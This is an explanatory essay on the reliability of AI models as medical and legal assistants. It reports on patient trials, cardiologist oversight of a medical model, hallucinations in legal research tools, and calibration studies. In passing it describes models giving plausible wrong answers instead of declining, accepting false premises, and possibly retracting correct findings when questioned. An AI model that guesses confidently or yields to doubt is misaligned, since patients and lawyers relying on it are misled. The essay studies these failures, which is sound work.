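*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read a description of a medical problem, listed the conditions they thought might be responsible, and decided what to do, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups could ask a model for help. The control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

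Given the full description directly, the models nearly always named at least one relevant condition. Much of that was lost in conversation:

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full description | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned by the model while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Listed by the participant afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

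The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control group as in the groups with a model. The groups with a model were no better than the control group at choosing what to do next. Participants chose the right course of action 43% of the time, while the models alone averaged 56.3%.

In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the relevant information, and in 9 of those 16 the participant never added any more symptoms. Neither a larger model nor a vote among many can take account of a symptom that nobody has mentioned, although a follow-up question from the model could elicit it.

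The models also gave participants too many conditions to choose from. They suggested an average of 2.21 per conversation, and only 34% of these were right. Participants kept an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were right, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. One participant said the AI had seemed pretty confident.

Some of the models' errors depended on wording. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Asking again in different words might have exposed the error, but a patient who asks only once has no way to notice it.

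Exam results did not predict any of this. On MedQA questions about the same conditions, models sometimes scored above 80% where their users scored below 20%. Conversations with a second model playing the patient also went better than conversations with real people. A developer who tested only with simulated patients would have overestimated how much real patients benefit.

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ date from 2024. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, so the trial is stronger evidence about how to test medical chatbots than about how well current ones perform.

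### Doctors with and without a model

Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and the AI alone did better than either group. In another, doctors using a language model were only marginally better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. If doctors can't tell when the model is right, they may overrule it when they should follow it.

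Human oversight worked better in a 2026 trial of AMIE, a medical language model from Google. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that general cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of AMIE's responses. The cardiologists usually caught these, and with AMIE's help they made fewer errors overall and produced assessments that evaluators preferred. If hallucinations occur independently, a doctor who reads 20 such responses has a 74% chance of seeing at least one hallucination, so even this rate requires constant checking.

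Oversight may have worked because of the kind of error AMIE made. In one case, it described an abnormality of the heart muscle that the scan report did not mention. A cardiologist can find that mistake by comparing the response with the report, but no such record would reveal a wrong judgment about an ambiguous X-ray.

When the cardiologists asked AMIE about a hallucination, it corrected itself. This is reassuring only if AMIE also maintains true statements when a doctor questions them. A model that changes its answer whenever someone expresses doubt would correct every hallucination it was asked about, but it would also retract many sound findings.

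*Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review, found that newer models answer common factual health questions acceptably but that their accuracy drops quickly on complex or rare diseases. It also describes an evaluation programme that tested a model's outputs in real use for three years, during which the share of safe answers rose from 80% to 99%. The improvement shows that continued checking can make answers safer, but a patient with a rare disease can't infer from the overall rate how safe the answers are for that disease.

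### Legal research tools

In law, searchable collections of statutes and judgments should make errors easier to catch. Companies that sell legal research tools connect a model to such a collection so that it retrieves documents before answering. In 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested whether this removes hallucinations. They put about 200 legal questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and checked the answers by hand.

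An answer counted as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that didn't support it. By that standard, the retrieval-based legal tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database. Retrieval reduced hallucinations, but by much less than some vendors had implied in their advertising.

Some questions contained a false premise. One asked why Justice Ginsburg had dissented in *Obergefell*, the case that legalised same-sex marriage across the United States. She had actually joined the majority. One tool accepted the premise and added more false information about the case. Humanity's First Exam found that models from 2026 made related errors in 8% of their wrong answers, either accepting a false premise or solving the well-known version of a puzzle after the question had changed a detail.

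The vendors have updated their products since 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's tools, but how the mistakes occurred still matters. A search can return a real judgment that a later court has overruled, or one that applies in a different state. Software can easily confirm that a cited case exists, but checking that it supports the point requires reading it. A lawyer who sees a working link to a real case may be less likely to check than one who sees no link.

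### Whether models signal doubt

Users could tolerate more errors if models reliably signalled which answers were doubtful. Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that early versions of three families of models often avoided questions they couldn't answer. Larger versions, trained to follow instructions, answered more questions correctly but avoided far fewer, and often gave a plausible wrong answer instead. When people checked the answers, they frequently overlooked errors on difficult questions. The researchers found no level of difficulty, however low, at which users could rely on every answer.

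The leading models of early 2025, all since replaced, were inaccurate and poorly calibrated on *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). Models of 2026 get far more questions right but still seldom decline to answer. In Kelly and colleagues' study, which used another model to label the wrong answers, only 4% of those answers were noncommittal. That fits Kalai and colleagues' point about scoring that rewards guessing.

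Expressions of doubt were more common, but their frequency varied by company. Anthropic's models hedged or offered alternatives in 39% of the labelled cases, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. When a second model repeated the labelling, the figures were 26%, 10% and 6%. OpenAI's models ranked first and second for reliability, so models that were right more often did not express more doubt when wrong.

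Hedging helps a user only if it is less common in right answers than in wrong ones, and Kelly and colleagues did not label the right answers for hedging. Suppose a model is wrong on 7% of questions and hedges on 39% of its wrong answers. If it also hedges on 39% of its right answers, a hedged answer is no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. If it hedges on only 5% of its right answers, 37% of its hedged answers are wrong, and a user should check all of them. Nearly 5% of its unhedged answers are also wrong, so confidently worded answers would carry less risk, but still some.

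These results don't settle whether larger models are better calibrated. Settling that would require comparing stated confidence with accuracy in models that differ only in size, on rare as well as common cases. Size alone did not make stated confidence a reliable guide to accuracy in the open models that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested.

### Experts share errors too

A model that shares errors with other models may still be safer than human experts, whose mistakes are not independent either. Experts learn from the same textbooks, follow the same guidelines and see similar patients, so three specialists may agree because they were all taught the same outdated rule.

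Answer keys written by experts also contain mistakes. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found 16 reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. A model that answered all 99 correctly would score about 84% on that key. The error rate may differ in other subjects, but a gap of a few points between two models on such questions could be due to errors in the key as much as to the models' ability.

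Humanity's First Exam had four people answer the original question in each family, using only pen and paper or a plain notepad. In the families kept for the final exam, 90.8% of their answers were right, below the single-try scores of the twelve best models. The comparison slightly favours people, because the researchers had dropped families in which fewer than three of the four got the original right. But a person with a calculator or a second look would have avoided some of the slips, and nobody tested whether people answer consistently across all four variants.

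People also made the same mistakes as each other. When asked about an event that never happened, three of the four named a real treaty instead, much as the legal tool had accepted the false claim that Ginsburg dissented.

People's and models' errors overlapped little. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy, were among the models' weakest tasks. Across 19 types of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. If the same is true of professional work, a person and a model may catch more of each other's errors than two people or two models would. But this works only if the person can tell which of the two is right, as the radiology study illustrates.

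The comparison also has to match the user's real options. For a patient at home at night, the alternative to a chatbot may be a web search, which did better in the trial by Bean and colleagues. For a general cardiologist with a complex case, the alternative is working without AMIE, and cardiologists made more errors that way.

### Matching the check to the error

Asking a model the same question several times can reveal errors that vary between answers, and it is most useful with weaker models. In Kelly and colleagues' results, a single answer from Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had a 68.7% chance of being right, while an answer it gave four times in a row had at least a 76% chance. For GPT-6.2 Astra, if its persistent errors take the same form each time, four matching answers might raise the chance only from 97.8% to 97.9%.

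Rewording a question is a better test than repeating it exactly, because some answers change with small details, as the advice on the brain haemorrhage did. When rewording, a patient can also add information, such as every symptom, its timing and any medicines, and ask what other details are needed.

Catching an error that a model's answers share requires a source that doesn't depend on the model. Suppose a lawyer asks whether an old judgment still stands, and five answers agree that it does. A second model may have learned from the same outdated commentary, but the lawyer can settle the question by reading the judgment and looking up later cases that cite it. In medicine, a blood test or scan can provide the same kind of check, because it adds evidence about the patient that no model had.

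Average scores are least useful to someone with an unusual problem. Suppose 2% of a clinic's patients have rare diseases, and a model gets 98% of the other cases right. Its overall accuracy is 96.8% if it gets 40% of the rare cases right, and 96.0% if it gets none of them right.

A clinic that cares about its rare cases has to test the model on them separately, and it needs more of them than it may expect. Even if the model gets 20 out of 20 right, its true error rate on rare cases could plausibly be as high as 14%.
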